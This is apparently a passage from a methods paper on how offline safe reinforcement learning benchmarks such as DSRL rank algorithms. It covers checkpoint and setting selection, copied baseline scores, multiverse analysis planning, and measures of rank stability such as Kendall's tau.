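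Different implementations can reach similar results at different speeds. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO with a Lagrange multiplier on one task, Ant Velocity, in both CRAX and SafetyGymnasium. The two versions differ in how they simulate ground contact, how large the networks are and how they keep actions within bounds. With ten seeds each, both ended with a reward near 3,000 and a cost that fluctuated around the limit of 25. But CRAX reached its plateau after about 1.0 million steps and SafetyGymnasium after about 1.9 million, so a study that stopped at one million would have found a large difference.

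The Circle tasks in DSRL are less reassuring. SafetyGymnasium and BulletSafetyGym define them almost identically, yet three of the seven algorithms are safe on CarCircle in BulletSafetyGym and none is safe on CarCircle1 in SafetyGymnasium. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer episodes and shorter simulation steps make the SafetyGymnasium version harder. The two tasks also have different recorded data and cost limits, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the simulator.

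### A change of leader on Point Push

Tomilin and colleagues trained four algorithms on CRAX's Point Push task, in which a robot pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. They set a cost limit of 25 and varied one training setting at a time. Three of the algorithms build on PPO: PPOLag uses a Lagrange multiplier, PPOPID adjusts the multiplier with a feedback controller, and P3O uses a penalty factor that grows after violations. The fourth, FOCOPS, limits its updates without clipping. Each cell shows the average reward over three seeds, with the cost in brackets.

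| Setting | FOCOPS | PPOLag | PPOPID | P3O | First under the usual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 50.3 (24.2) | 25.3 (24.6) | 31.4 (25.2) | 34.0 (25.3) | FOCOPS |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 49.8 (24.6) | 10.1 (24.7) | 8.5 (25.0) | 20.9 (25.8) | FOCOPS |
| Learning rate 0.001 | 47.7 (24.9) | 51.4 (25.1) | 58.4 (24.7) | 60.2 (25.3) | PPOPID |
| No bonus for random actions | 53.5 (26.4) | 4.7 (24.6) | 4.0 (21.1) | 9.8 (24.6) | P3O |
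| Clipping at 0.2 | 50.3 (24.2) | 74.7 (25.1) | 75.3 (24.9) | 66.7 (25.4) | PPOPID |
| Clipping at 0.1 | 50.3 (24.2) | 81.2 (24.9) | 81.4 (25.1) | 82.1 (25.9) | PPOLag |

The default learning rate is 0.0005 and the default clipping value is 0.3. Clipping does not apply to FOCOPS, so the last two rows repeat its default score.

Every algorithm comes first in at least one row, but some of these changes in ranking deserve less weight than others. The order among the three PPO methods depends on tiny differences in cost, and a tolerance of one unit would put P3O first at the higher learning rate and at the lowest clipping value.

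The change between FOCOPS and the others is much larger. Stricter clipping alone raises the PPO methods' rewards from between 25 and 34 to above 81. In a separate sweep with longer training, changing one of FOCOPS's own settings raised its reward from 52.8 to 71.2 at a safe cost. After this tuning, the PPO methods would still lead, but by about 10 points instead of 31.

Tomilin and colleagues note this reversal, but their main comparison uses the default clipping value. At that value, FOCOPS does best on Point Push, with a reward of 64.3. They describe FOCOPS as strongest on navigation tasks like this one. The sweep suggests that this strength depends partly on a default that works poorly for the other algorithms.

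They also found that the ordinary training settings affected reward much more than the settings that control safety did. This resembles the result of Engstrom and colleagues, where the part that gives the algorithm its name also explained less than the parts it shares with other algorithms.

Across the 11 settings tried for PPOLag on Point Push, the reward ranged from 4.7 to 81.2, but the cost only from 24.6 to 25.1. Five of the costs are below the limit of 25, four are above it, and two round to 25.0. As in the experiments of Li and colleagues, an algorithm that uses its whole cost allowance passes or fails more or less by chance.

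The paper also reports two sets of results for the default settings after 500 million training steps, one from the sweeps with three seeds and one from the main comparison with ten.

| Reward | Point Goal, 3 seeds | Point Goal, 10 seeds | Point Push, 3 seeds | Point Push, 10 seeds | Reacher Reach, 3 seeds | Reacher Reach, 10 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPOLag | 34.5 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 26.6 | 56.8 | 100.2 |
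| PPOPID | 34.6 | 34.0 | 20.8 | 17.2 | 67.9 | 89.4 |
| P3O | 34.5 | 33.6 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 31.4 | 98.6 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 37.2 | 52.8 | 64.3 | 120.7 | 149.4 |

On Point Goal the two sets agree to within a point. On Reacher Reach, where a robot arm has to reach a target, P3O's reward triples and PPOPID falls from second place to fourth, even though the team, algorithms and listed settings are the same. Seeds may not fully explain the difference, because all four rewards are higher in the main comparison. The main text describes scores from 128 test episodes per policy, while the appendix describes scores from training episodes. Some unlisted setting may also have changed.

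### Choosing a checkpoint with the simulator

Training programs save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, as they run, and researchers must choose which one to test. Seo and colleagues always use the last. Another option is to test many checkpoints in the simulator and report the best, but an offline algorithm is supposed to learn without access to a simulator.

Choosing the best checkpoint after testing can improve the reported result a lot, even when no checkpoint is really better than another. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their test scores differ only by noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best score will be about 1.54$\sigma$ above the average. Safety results are especially vulnerable to this kind of selection. Suppose five checkpoints have costs of 23, 19, 26, 18 and 24, and the limit is 20. A researcher who uses the last checkpoint reports an unsafe policy, while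 one who picks the safest after testing reports a safe policy.

In published comparisons on Atari 100k, two methods, CURL and SUNRISE, seemed to improve clearly on an older one called DER. Their scores came from a protocol that relies on the best score seen during training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER with the same kind of protocol, most of the improvement disappeared.

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that many offline methods depend on extensive, undocumented testing in the simulator to choose their settings. They propose that researchers report how much of this testing each method used, so that readers don't directly compare a method tuned with hundreds of trials to one tuned with a few.

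Some use of the simulator is defensible, because an engineer would normally test several candidates before putting a robot to work, and a benchmark might reasonably imitate that. But then every algorithm needs the same number of tries, and the final scores should come from new episodes. Kim and colleagues at least state their selection rule, which is to report the safe agent with the highest return. Without such a statement, a reader cannot tell whether a method learned to be safe or someone selected the moments when it happened to be safe.

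### Copying baseline scores between papers

DSRL took more than 50,000 CPU hours and 800 GPU hours to produce, so later papers often reuse its numbers. This saves computing time and protects older methods from careless reimplementation by researchers whose own methods compete with them.

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) state in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that some of their baseline scores come from the DSRL implementation and others from official code. Most of the scores for the older algorithms match the published DSRL table exactly, while the scores for their own method, B2R, come from new runs. A difference in score between B2R and CDT therefore also reflects differences in the two teams' code, tuning and seeds.

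Copying can also introduce errors. On DroneRun, Su and colleagues give BCQ-Lag a reward of 0.42 and a cost of 2.47. In the DSRL table, those scores belong to BEAR-Lag, in the neighbouring column, and BCQ-Lag has a reward of 0.72 and a cost of 5.54. Su and colleagues most likely copied from the wrong column, since they leave BEAR-Lag out of their comparison. The copied figures rank BCQ-Lag above CPQ and COptiDICE on this task, but its DSRL figures would rank it below both. B2R's position is the same either way.

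Papers also repeat each other's verdicts on algorithms, just as they repeat numbers. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) cites the DSRL paper when it describes COptiDICE as struggling on recent benchmarks. In DSRL, COptiDICE is unsafe on 30 of the 38 tasks. Seo and colleagues, who use one cost limit per task instead of an average over three, found it unsafe on 19. Both results are poor, but the second is less severe, and a paper that cites only one of them presents a result that depends on that team's choices as a fact about the algorithm.

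Copied scores can also make one set of runs look like several, as with the CDT scores that Kim and colleagues share with Keswani and colleagues. Before counting replications, an analyst should look for scores that agree to the last digit.

### Choosing a setting for each task after the evaluation

Seo and colleagues are unusually open about a third practice, choosing a setting for each task after the test. DexDICE's count of 36 safe tasks relies on choosing its filter setting this way, and they label it exploratory and report it separately from the main count of 31.

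In their single-task results, the cost on PointCircle2 falls substantially, from 1.30 ± 0.07 to 0.93 ± 0.19. On PointPush2, it falls from 1.08 ± 0.19 to 0.96 ± 0.10, but those ranges overlap heavily, so this part of the gain may be due to chance.

A simple calculation shows how easily this happens. Suppose that a method's true normalised cost is 1.05 under all six settings, and that each test has an error with standard deviation 0.1. A single test puts the cost at or below 1 with probability 0.31. The probability that at least one of six independent tests does so is

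$$1 - (1 - 0.31)^6 \approx 0.89.$$

An unsafe method would thus pass on nearly nine tasks out of ten, although none of its settings makes it safe.

Choosing a setting for each task can be reasonable, because tasks differ and a single setting may be unfair to a method that is sensitive to its settings. The problem is using the same test to choose the setting and to score the method. A researcher can avoid this by choosing the setting with one group of seeds, retraining with new seeds, and reporting only the results from the new seeds. The comparison is fair if the researcher tries the same number of settings for each method.

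### The interquartile mean and bootstrap intervals

Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarizing many runs with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the scores left after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. It is less affected by individual extreme runs than the ordinary mean, and it uses more of the data than the median, which can stay the same even if an algorithm scores zero on nearly half the tasks.

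In this invented example, two methods each have five runs on one task. A quarter of five is 1.25, which the usual software rounds down to 1, so it drops one run at each end.

| Method | Rewards of the five runs | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.62, 0.64, 0.65, 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.52, 0.55, 0.57, 0.60, 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

A has the higher interquartile mean, but B has the higher mean because one of A's runs failed. Both summaries are valid, but the mean is more relevant to someone who will train once and use the result, while the interquartile mean is more relevant to someone who can train several times and discard a failed run.

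A bootstrap interval shows how much such a summary could have differed with other runs. For method A, one draws five runs at random, with replacement, from the five observed, computes their interquartile mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results. It runs from 0.27 to 0.66 for A and from 0.53 to 0.62 for B. A's interquartile mean is higher in about 74 per cent of paired draws, which is far too few to establish which method ranks higher.

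A's interval is wide because the failed run appears at least three times in about 6 per cent of draws, and trimming then removes only one copy of it. But the bootstrap can only resample existing runs. If A fails once in ten runs on average, a set of five runs will include no failure 59 per cent of the time, and the interval will then be misleadingly narrow.

When there are several tasks, Agarwal and colleagues draw runs separately within each task and pool all the scores before trimming. Every draw then contains the same tasks, and the larger pool makes the interval more stable. The interval includes only the uncertainty from training runs on those tasks, not the uncertainty from the choice of tasks or dataset.

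The interquartile mean suits reward better than cost. Suppose that five runs of a safe learning algorithm have average costs of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 90, with a limit of 20. The interquartile mean is 10.3, which is under the limit, but the ordinary mean is 25.8, which is over it. The constraint applies to expected cost and is meant to account for runs like the one with a cost of 90. Trimming the costs would make this algorithm appear safe by excluding the run that puts it over the limit.

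## Choosing the alternatives and planning the runs

Planning a multiverse analysis starts with deciding which filters, cost limits and labelling cutoffs to include, and then how many runs they require. The choice of options comes first because an analyst may have good reasons to prefer one option to another. This isn't true of seeds, which only repeat the same study.

### Which alternatives qualify

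Simonsohn and colleagues require each alternative to fit the theory, be statistically valid and not duplicate another. In a benchmark, each alternative must therefore test the claim behind the ranking, give every algorithm a working dataset, and differ enough from the others to be worth running. For example, keeping 90 per cent of the trajectories is practically the same alternative as keeping 91 per cent.

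Competent researchers will still draw up different lists of alternatives. Simonsohn and colleagues do not expect their method to end such disagreements, but it can show what causes them. Two teams may reach different conclusions because they accept different analyses as valid, or because they accept the same analyses but each report only a few of them.

Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, object that published multiverse analyses rarely explain why their options count as arbitrary. They describe three ways in which options can fail to be interchangeable:

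- One option measures the quantity of interest better than another, as a full questionnaire does compared with a single item from it.
- The options estimate different effects, for instance because they control for different variables.
- One option gives a much less precise estimate. In one study they cite, the exclusion rules left anywhere from 114 to 300 participants.

They then sort choices into three types. Options that are equivalent on all these counts belong in the same multiverse. If they are not equivalent, the analyst should drop the worse ones or study them separately. If the analyst cannot tell whether they are equivalent, the multiverse is exploratory and should show each option's results separately, because the choice may matter even though nobody knows which option is right.

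### Four choices in DSRL

Density filtering can be of any type, depending on how much data it removes and how it selects that data. Randomly dropping 10 or 20 per cent of the trajectories leaves the task and cost limit unchanged and the data mixture roughly the same, so these options are close to equivalent. Dropping 90 per cent would leave about 65 trajectories in CarRun, and the ranking would show which algorithm performs best with very little data. Thinning only the crowded regions is an uncertain case, because it also changes the data mixture.

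The tempting dataset needs its own multiverse because it poses a different problem from the complete one: an algorithm can no longer succeed by copying trajectories that are both safe and high-reward. Whether "half" means half of the range or half of the trajectories is a choice to vary within that multiverse, since both readings fit the published description.

The outlier filter also belongs in a separate multiverse, where the share of false records can vary, because nobody who wanted to rank algorithms on clean data would choose a dataset with false costs.

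The cost limit is harder to classify because its role depends on the claim being tested. If a factory permits a cost of 20, results at a limit of 80 are irrelevant to it. If a paper claims that its algorithm is good at safe learning in general, limits of 10, 20 and 25 are conventions that another team could have set differently, so all of them belong in the multiverse. Most rankings do not come with a claim precise enough to settle this, so it is safest to treat the limit as uncertain, run several limits and report the results for each separately.

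An analyst who is unsure whether two options are similar enough can check, but the check must not use the ranking. Del Giudice and Gangestad judge a doubtful measure by how it correlates with other measures of the same thing, never by whether it produces the hoped-for effect. For two density settings, the equivalent would be to compare the share of safe trajectories in each dataset. Keeping only the settings that produced the same winner would remove the rank reversals the study is meant to find.

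### Whether poor universes can hide a real effect

The number of universes multiplies with every choice, so a few poor options can leave most universes with at least one of them. If each of five choices has one sound option and one poor one, only 1 universe in 32 uses sound options throughout. With two poor options per choice, it is 1 in 243.

Del Giudice and Gangestad show the danger with simulated data on 300 people, in which inflammation has a true effect of 0.20 on depression. They first combine 19 ways to measure inflammation, 16 sets of control variables and 4 rules for outliers, without asking whether the options are equivalent. The median effect across these 1,216 universes is 0.01, and only 27 per cent of the effects are statistically significant. A reader would probably conclude that inflammation has no effect.

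They then remove the options that are clearly worse, which leaves two measures and three outlier rules. The remaining uncertainty is whether to control for fatigue. In the simulation, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue, so controlling for it distorts the estimate, but a researcher with real data might not know this. They therefore build two multiverses of six universes each, one without the control and one with it. All six effects are significant and lie between 0.14 and 0.16 without the control, but they lie between −0.04 and 0.01 when it is included.

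The same thing could happen in a benchmark. Suppose an algorithm ranks first with the complete data, and an analyst adds versions with 1, 2, 5 and 10 per cent of the trajectories. If the algorithm needs a lot of data, it may fall behind another in four fifths of the universes, although nobody would train it on so little.

One reply is that the summary was more misleading here than the choice of universes. A specification curve of all 1,216 results shows that the sign of the effect depends strongly on fatigue, and Del Giudice and Gangestad accept that most investigators would notice this. Short et al. add that removing defensible but unequal options is not always right. If the aim is to explain why published results disagree, the multiverse should include the analyses that researchers use, even the weaker ones.

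Each position is right for a different question. An analyst who wants to know whether CDT is better than BC-Safe should prune the options first. If the question is whether another paper could have reported a different winner, the analyst should keep every convention found in the literature. Pruning gives the analyst more influence over the result, which is why Del Giudice and Gangestad require a detailed justification for each classification.

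### Writing the grid down

Short et al. recommend recording and preregistering the choices, their options, the excluded combinations and the planned analysis before computing any results. The grid below is an example of such a record for an invented study of DSRL.

| Choice | Options | Classification | Place in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of trajectories kept at random | 100, 90 or 80% | Equivalent | Varied within each multiverse |
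| Discarding filter | None, tempting or low-reward | Not equivalent | Separate multiverses |
| Outliers | None or 5% | Not equivalent | Separate multiverses |
| Cost limit | The three DSRL limits for each simulator | Uncertain | Varied, with separate results for each limit |
| Tolerance at the limit | 0 or 2% | Equivalent | Rescoring |
| Reward scale | Fixed for the task or taken from the dataset in use | Equivalent | Rescoring |
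| List of tasks | All 38 or only the robot tasks | Uncertain | Rescoring |

The first three rows give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 versions of the training data, which form six multiverses of three versions each.

The analyst then lists every combination on its own line and marks it as one to run, one that can reuse another run, or one to exclude, with a reason. Options that are sound individually can fail together. Short et al. give the example of a strict outlier rule in a small sample with a complex model. Several combinations in a safe learning benchmark need a mark:

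| Combination | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier filter with a cost limit of 0 | Impossible | No cost can be below 0 |
| BC-Safe when no trajectory meets the limit | Impossible | There is nothing to train on |
| Outlier filter first, tempting filter second | Exclude | The second filter removes the false records |
| BC-All at several cost limits | Reuse | Its training ignores the limit |
| BC-All with and without outliers | Reuse | Its training ignores rewards and costs |

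The problem in the third row is easy to miss. If the outlier filter is applied first, the tempting filter then deletes the trajectories that the outlier filter falsified, so the dataset is labelled as corrupted but contains few or no false records. Applying the tempting filter first avoids this.

The outlier filter also depends on the cost limit, because the filter sets the false costs below that limit. A false cost of 60 looks safe at a limit of 80 but not at 20. If the analyst sets every false cost below the lowest limit in the grid, the same dataset can be used for all the limits.

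### Counting the runs

With DSRL's seven algorithms, 38 tasks, three cost limits and three seeds, training each combination separately would take

$$7 \times 38 \times 3 \times 3 = 2{,}394$$

runs, and 18 versions of the data would take 43,092.

This count is a maximum because CDT and BC-All do not use the limit in training, so each needs only one training run per task and seed. The other five algorithms need three. With 38 tasks and 3 seeds, one version of the data therefore takes (5 × 3 + 2) × 38 × 3 = 1,938 runs.

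| Plan | Training runs |
|---|---|
| One version of the data, every combination trained | 2,394 |
| 18 versions, every combination trained | 43,092 |
| 18 versions, with CDT and BC-All trained once for all limits | 34,884 |
| The same, with BC-All policies reused for the outlier versions | 33,858 |

The experiments by Liu and colleagues took over 50,000 CPU hours and 800 GPU hours in total. Only CDT ran on GPUs, and the longest run took about a day. Multiplying the totals by 18 gives about 900,000 CPU hours and 14,400 GPU hours. If a CPU hour means one core for one hour, a 64-core machine would need about 19 months for the CPU part. These estimates may be too high, because the reported hours probably include the filter experiments as well as the main comparison.

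Choices that only change the scoring add universes without adding runs. In the grid above, two tolerances, two reward scales and two task lists give eight ways to score each version of the data at each limit, so the study has 18 × 3 × 8 = 432 universes. A third tolerance would raise this to 648 with almost no extra computation. To rescore the runs this way, the analyst must save the reward and cost of every test episode along with its seed and limit, because averages over three limits, like those in the DSRL tables, are not enough.

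### Random samples of universes

Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random subset of universes when the full set is too large. The analyst numbers the universes, draws some without replacement, and runs every algorithm in each one drawn, so all comparisons use the same data.

Suppose a grid has 1,024 versions of the training data and the analyst draws 100. If CDT leads in 60 of those 100, the estimate for the whole grid is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. This margin covers only the sampling of universes, not the noise between seeds.

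A random sample can easily miss rare reversals. If the order changes in only 10 of the 1,024 versions, a sample of 100 misses all ten about 36 per cent of the time. Sampling therefore supports a claim such as "CDT usually leads" better than it supports "CDT always leads".

### Fractional factorial designs

A fractional factorial design replaces the random draw with a balanced selection. For example, an analysis might vary three choices with two options each: the share of trajectories kept, the dataset release, and the number of training updates. The full grid has eight combinations, but the design below uses four. The last column shows invented values for CDT's reward minus BC-Safe's, assuming both are safe.

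| Run | Trajectories kept | Release | Updates | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Old | 200,000 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 80% | Old | 100,000 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 100% | New | 100,000 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 80% | New | 200,000 | −0.04 |

Every option appears twice, and every pair of options from two different choices appears once. To estimate the effect of keeping fewer trajectories, the analyst subtracts the average of runs 1 and 3 from the average of runs 2 and 4. The result is −0.01 − 0.11 = −0.12, so CDT's lead shrinks with less data.

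Using fewer runs makes some results ambiguous. The same calculation for the number of updates gives 0.03 − 0.07 = −0.04. This could mean that longer training reduces CDT's lead, or that the number of updates is irrelevant and dropping trajectories does more harm in the new release than in the old one. The four runs are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

Larger designs are safer. With five choices of two options each, 16 of the 32 combinations are enough to separate the effect of each choice and the interaction between each pair, if interactions among three or more choices are negligible. A reversal that occurs in only one of the omitted combinations will still go unnoticed.

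### The Gaussian process surrogate

Some choices, such as the cost limit or the share of false records, can take any value in a range, so no grid can include every option. Bell and colleagues handle such choices with a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the results of universes nobody has run. Theirs is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar settings give similar results and attaches an uncertainty to each prediction. The method has four steps:

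1. Choose a first set of settings spread evenly over the range, and run them.
2. Fit the Gaussian process to the results.
3. Choose the next settings where a run would most reduce the total uncertainty, and run them.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results answer the question.

In the third step, the next setting is

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x} \int_{\mathcal{X}} \sigma^2(p \mid X \cup \{x\})\, dp,$$

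where $\mathcal{X}$ is the whole range of settings, $X$ is the set already run, and $\sigma^2(p \mid \cdot)$ is the variance of the prediction at setting $p$. For a given fitted model, this variance depends on where the runs are and not on their results, so the program can calculate the benefit of a run before doing it.

Searching to reduce uncertainty differs from ordinary tuning, which looks for the best values of the settings. Bell and colleagues compared the two on a small classifier with two settings, giving each the same starting points and 23 further trials. Tuning suggested a single good region. The search to reduce uncertainty showed that this region was part of a long plateau, where many pairs of values worked equally well.

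Their first case study compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent, and which one was more accurate depended on the learning rate. They covered the range of learning rates and epsilon values with 96 settings. To test whether the learning rate and epsilon interact, they compared a model in which the two effects add up with one that allows an interaction. The results were 2,635 times as likely under the simpler model, which is strong evidence against an interaction.

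The second case study examined whether neural networks become less accurate on new data when they train on larger batches, meaning more examples per update. Bell and colleagues varied the learning rate and the batch size, which ranged from 16 to 8,192, across three network designs and three image datasets. On two of the datasets, accuracy stayed roughly stable as long as the learning rate rose with the batch size. The researchers found no consistent evidence that large batches reduce accuracy on new data once the learning rate is taken into account.

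The learning rate alone explained about 3 per cent of the variation and the batch size alone about 2 per cent, but the figures rose to 19 and 15 per cent when interactions were included. A small fractional design that ignored interactions could have missed the main finding.

The evidence for this interaction is weaker than the evidence against one in the first study. The results were only about 1.7 times as likely under the model with an interaction as under the model without one. The ratio rises to 2.9 if the third dataset, on which no network learned anything useful, is left out. Bell and colleagues also excluded 124 of the 224 runs because training either failed or did not reach 99 per cent accuracy on the training data. A multiverse analysis could also vary that threshold.

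All the experiments took 1,138 GPU hours and cost roughly $775. Applying the method to safe learning would require two changes. First, under the usual ranking rule, a policy's ranking jumps when it crosses the cost limit, which conflicts with the assumption that similar settings give similar results. An analyst should therefore model reward and cost separately and apply the ranking rule to the predictions. Second, the treatment of noise would have to change. Bell and colleagues trained one model per setting and assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but in safe learning the noise between seeds differs greatly between algorithms and tasks.

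### Selecting tasks that preserve the ranking

Running fewer tasks saves computing time in every universe. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, tested how well small selections of datasets reproduce the ranking from a full benchmark. They describe each dataset by features that do not depend on the competing models, such as its size or the statistics of its contents. They then compare several ways to select from them:

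- Farthest-first selection starts with the most unusual dataset and repeatedly adds the one least similar to any already selected.
- K-means selection sorts the datasets into clusters and takes the most central one from each.
- A- and D-optimality choose the datasets that would give the most precise estimates in a linear model of the features.
- Random selection serves as the baseline.

They measured success mainly by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings have the same order. On 112 datasets for classifying time series, their best method reached 0.95 with only five datasets. Random selection did almost as well, with an average correlation of about 0.92 over selections of 2 to 20 datasets, compared with about 0.95 for the better farthest-first method.

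On 30 datasets for recommender systems, no method beat random selection on this measure, and the typical method needed 15 datasets to reach 0.90. Gusev and Zaytsev attribute the difference to the features, which did not capture what makes one recommender better than another. In a simulation where they buried the useful features in noise, most of the advantage over random selection disappeared.

They recommend their procedure for benchmarks with more than 50 tasks. DSRL has 38 tasks and seven algorithms, so it is closer in size to the recommender benchmark, which has 30 datasets and nine models. A high correlation is also less reassuring with so few algorithms. If the top two of seven swap places and the others keep their ranks, the correlation is still 0.96, even though a different algorithm is now first.

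A selection of tasks that preserves the ranking on the complete data may also fail to preserve it on filtered data. For example, a selection without the Goal and Button tasks would understate how much filtering changes CDT's results. A simple precaution is to take one task from each of the eight families in DSRL: Goal, Button, Push, Velocity, Run, driving, and the Circle tasks of each simulator.

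With eight tasks, the 18 versions of the data need 17 × 8 × 3 × 18 = 7,344 runs instead of 34,884. The analyst can then run all 38 tasks on the versions where the order changed, and on a few where it did not. This second stage should use new seeds, because some of the reversals in the first stage will be due to chance.

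## Measuring how far a ranking moves

A multiverse analysis produces one ranking per universe, often several hundred. A specification curve can show how one comparison varies across universes, but seven algorithms form 21 pairs, so the analyst also needs measures that describe the whole ranking.

### Four measures of rank stability

In this invented example, four algorithms compete in five universes. Universe 1 is the published analysis.

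| Universe | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | A | B | C | D |
| 3 | B | A | C | D |
| 4 | A | C | B | D |
| 5 | C | B | A | D |

**Share of first places.** If $r_u(a)$ is the rank of algorithm $a$ in universe $u$ and there are $U$ universes, the share is

$$P_a = \frac{\#\{u : r_u(a) = 1\}}{U}.$$

A comes first in 60 per cent of the universes, and B and C in 20 per cent each. The measure counts only first places, so a close second is scored the same as last.

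The **range of ranks** for $a$ runs from $\min_u r_u(a)$ to $\max_u r_u(a)$. It is 1 to 3 for A, B and C, while D is always fourth. A single unusual universe can widen the range, and adding universes can never narrow it, so ranges tend to be wider in larger studies.

**Pairwise reversal rate.** For algorithms $a$ and $b$, this is the share of the other universes that reverse their published order:

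$$v_{ab} = \frac{\#\{u \neq 1 : u \text{ reverses the order of } a \text{ and } b\}}{U-1}.$$

A and B change places in universes 3 and 5, so their rate is 50 per cent. The rate is also 50 per cent for B and C, 25 per cent for A and C, and zero for the three pairs that include D. The average over all six pairs is 21 per cent. If there is no good reason to choose one universe as the reference, the analyst can compare universes with each other instead. When $a$ ranks above $b$ in a share $p$ of them, two universes drawn at random disagree about the pair with probability $2p(1-p)$.

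**Kendall's tau.** This compares two complete rankings of $n$ algorithms:

$$\tau = 1 - 2\,\frac{\text{number of reversed pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Universe 3 reverses one of the six pairs, so its tau with universe 1 is 0.67. Universe 5 reverses three, so its tau is 0. The average tau over universes 2 to 5 is 0.58, which equals 1 minus twice the average reversal rate. The two averages therefore give the same information, but the reversal rate is easier to explain.

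With seven algorithms, each reversed pair lowers tau by 2/21, or about 0.095. A tau of 0.90 means one pair has changed places, but it could be the top two or the bottom two.

Tau also depends on which algorithms are compared. Seven algorithms form 21 pairs, and if 5 of those pairs reverse, tau is 0.52. Adding three algorithms that always take the last three places, in the same order, raises the number of pairs to 45 and tau to 0.78, although the ranking of the original seven is no more stable.

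### Small changes in cost near the limit

In safe learning, the usual ranking rule can turn a tiny change in cost into a large change in rank. Suppose five of seven algorithms are safe, and the leader has a normalised cost of 0.99. If its cost rises to 1.01, it falls behind the other four safe algorithms to fifth place. Four pairs reverse, and tau drops to 0.62. By contrast, the cost of the last-place algorithm could rise tenfold without affecting any of the four measures.

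Chemingui and colleagues reran their method, O3SRL, with more seeds to check its stability. On DroneRun, its normalised cost was 0.68 ± 1.18 with three seeds and 0.74 ± 0.67 with six. They describe the results as stable, and both averages are under the limit, but both ± ranges extend well above it. On BallRun, the cost was zero with both three and six seeds, so the "safe" verdict is much more secure there.

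Papers also differ on whether a cost of exactly 1 is safe. Keswani and colleagues count it as safe, while Su and colleagues mark only agents with costs below 1 as safe. In a table rounded to two decimals, a printed 1.00 could be a cost slightly above or below 1.

One remedy is to report the expected rank. If the leader's measured cost has normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.05, the probability that it is truly safe is about 58 per cent at a measured cost of 0.99 and 42 per cent at 1.01. Between those two costs, its expected rank moves from 2.7 to 3.3, instead of from 1 to 5. The analyst can estimate the expected rank by resampling the seeds many times, ranking the algorithms in each draw, and averaging the ranks.

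### Unsafe agents, ties and partial orders

The usual rule orders unsafe agents by cost, which helps a researcher see which method is closest to working. But it gives the difference between eight and nine times the cost limit as much weight as the difference between first and second place. For someone who can't use an unsafe agent at all, the order of the unsafe agents doesn't matter, and they should all share last place. Su and colleagues mark the safe agents in their results table and highlight the one with the highest reward, which leaves the unsafe agents unordered.

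Ties complicate tau. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, score each pair of algorithms as 1 if two rankings agree on its order, −1 if they disagree, and 0 if either ranking has a tie. If four of seven algorithms are unsafe and share last place, 6 of the 21 pairs score 0. Averaged over all pairs, a ranking compared with itself then gets only 0.71. A version called tau-b corrects for this:

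$$\tau_b = \frac{S - D}{\sqrt{(N - t_1)(N - t_2)}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $S$ is the number in the same order in both rankings, $D$ is the number in opposite order, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the numbers of ties in the first and second rankings. In the example this gives 15/15 = 1, as it should.

An analyst may also want to treat nearly equal scores as ties. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that sorts accuracies into bins one per cent wide and gives every model in a bin the same rank, but two almost identical scores can still fall in neighbouring bins. If any two scores within 0.05 of each other count as a tie instead, an algorithm can tie with two others that do not tie with each other, as the middle one does when the rewards are 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58.

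A partial order avoids both problems because it can leave a pair of algorithms undecided. The analyst ranks one algorithm above another only if its cost is clearly under the limit and the other's is clearly over it, or if both are clearly safe and its reward is clearly higher. "Clearly" could mean that a 95 per cent interval excludes the limit, for cost, or excludes zero, for the difference in reward. A reversal then requires one algorithm to rank above the other in one universe and below it in another.

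A stricter partial order, which needs no cost limit, ranks one algorithm above another only if the first has at least as much reward and no more cost, and is better on at least one of the two. The cautious, moderate and fast policies invented earlier would all remain unordered, because among them higher reward always comes with higher cost. Partial orders can leave many pairs undecided, so the analyst should report how many.

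### The 288 rankings of Nießl and colleagues

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, ran a multiverse analysis on an existing benchmark. It had compared 13 methods of predicting the survival of cancer patients on 18 datasets. They reused its results and varied four choices:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
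| Datasets | All 18, or one of eight groups of 8 to 10 with a shared feature, such as few patients | 9 |
| Performance measure | Integrated Brier score or concordance index | 2 |
| Missing results, where a method failed to run | Four rules for filling them in | 4 |
| Aggregation over datasets | Mean, median, mean rank, or number of first places | 4 |

These make 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 universes. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one universe, and another four reached second at best. The remaining method, Kaplan-Meier, is a baseline that uses no information about individual patients, and its best rank was third. Ten methods finished last or joint last in at least one universe.

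The distribution of ranks is less extreme than the range, and the range alone makes the benchmark look almost random. For example, a method called Clinical Only ranked first or second in about half of the universes.

An honest researcher would be unlikely to try all 288 combinations to make a favourite method look good, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a more limited search. They started from the original settings, went through the four choices one at a time, and kept whichever option was best for a given method. Eight methods reached their best possible rank this way, and three more came within one place of it. Eleven of the 13 methods needed no more than two changes.

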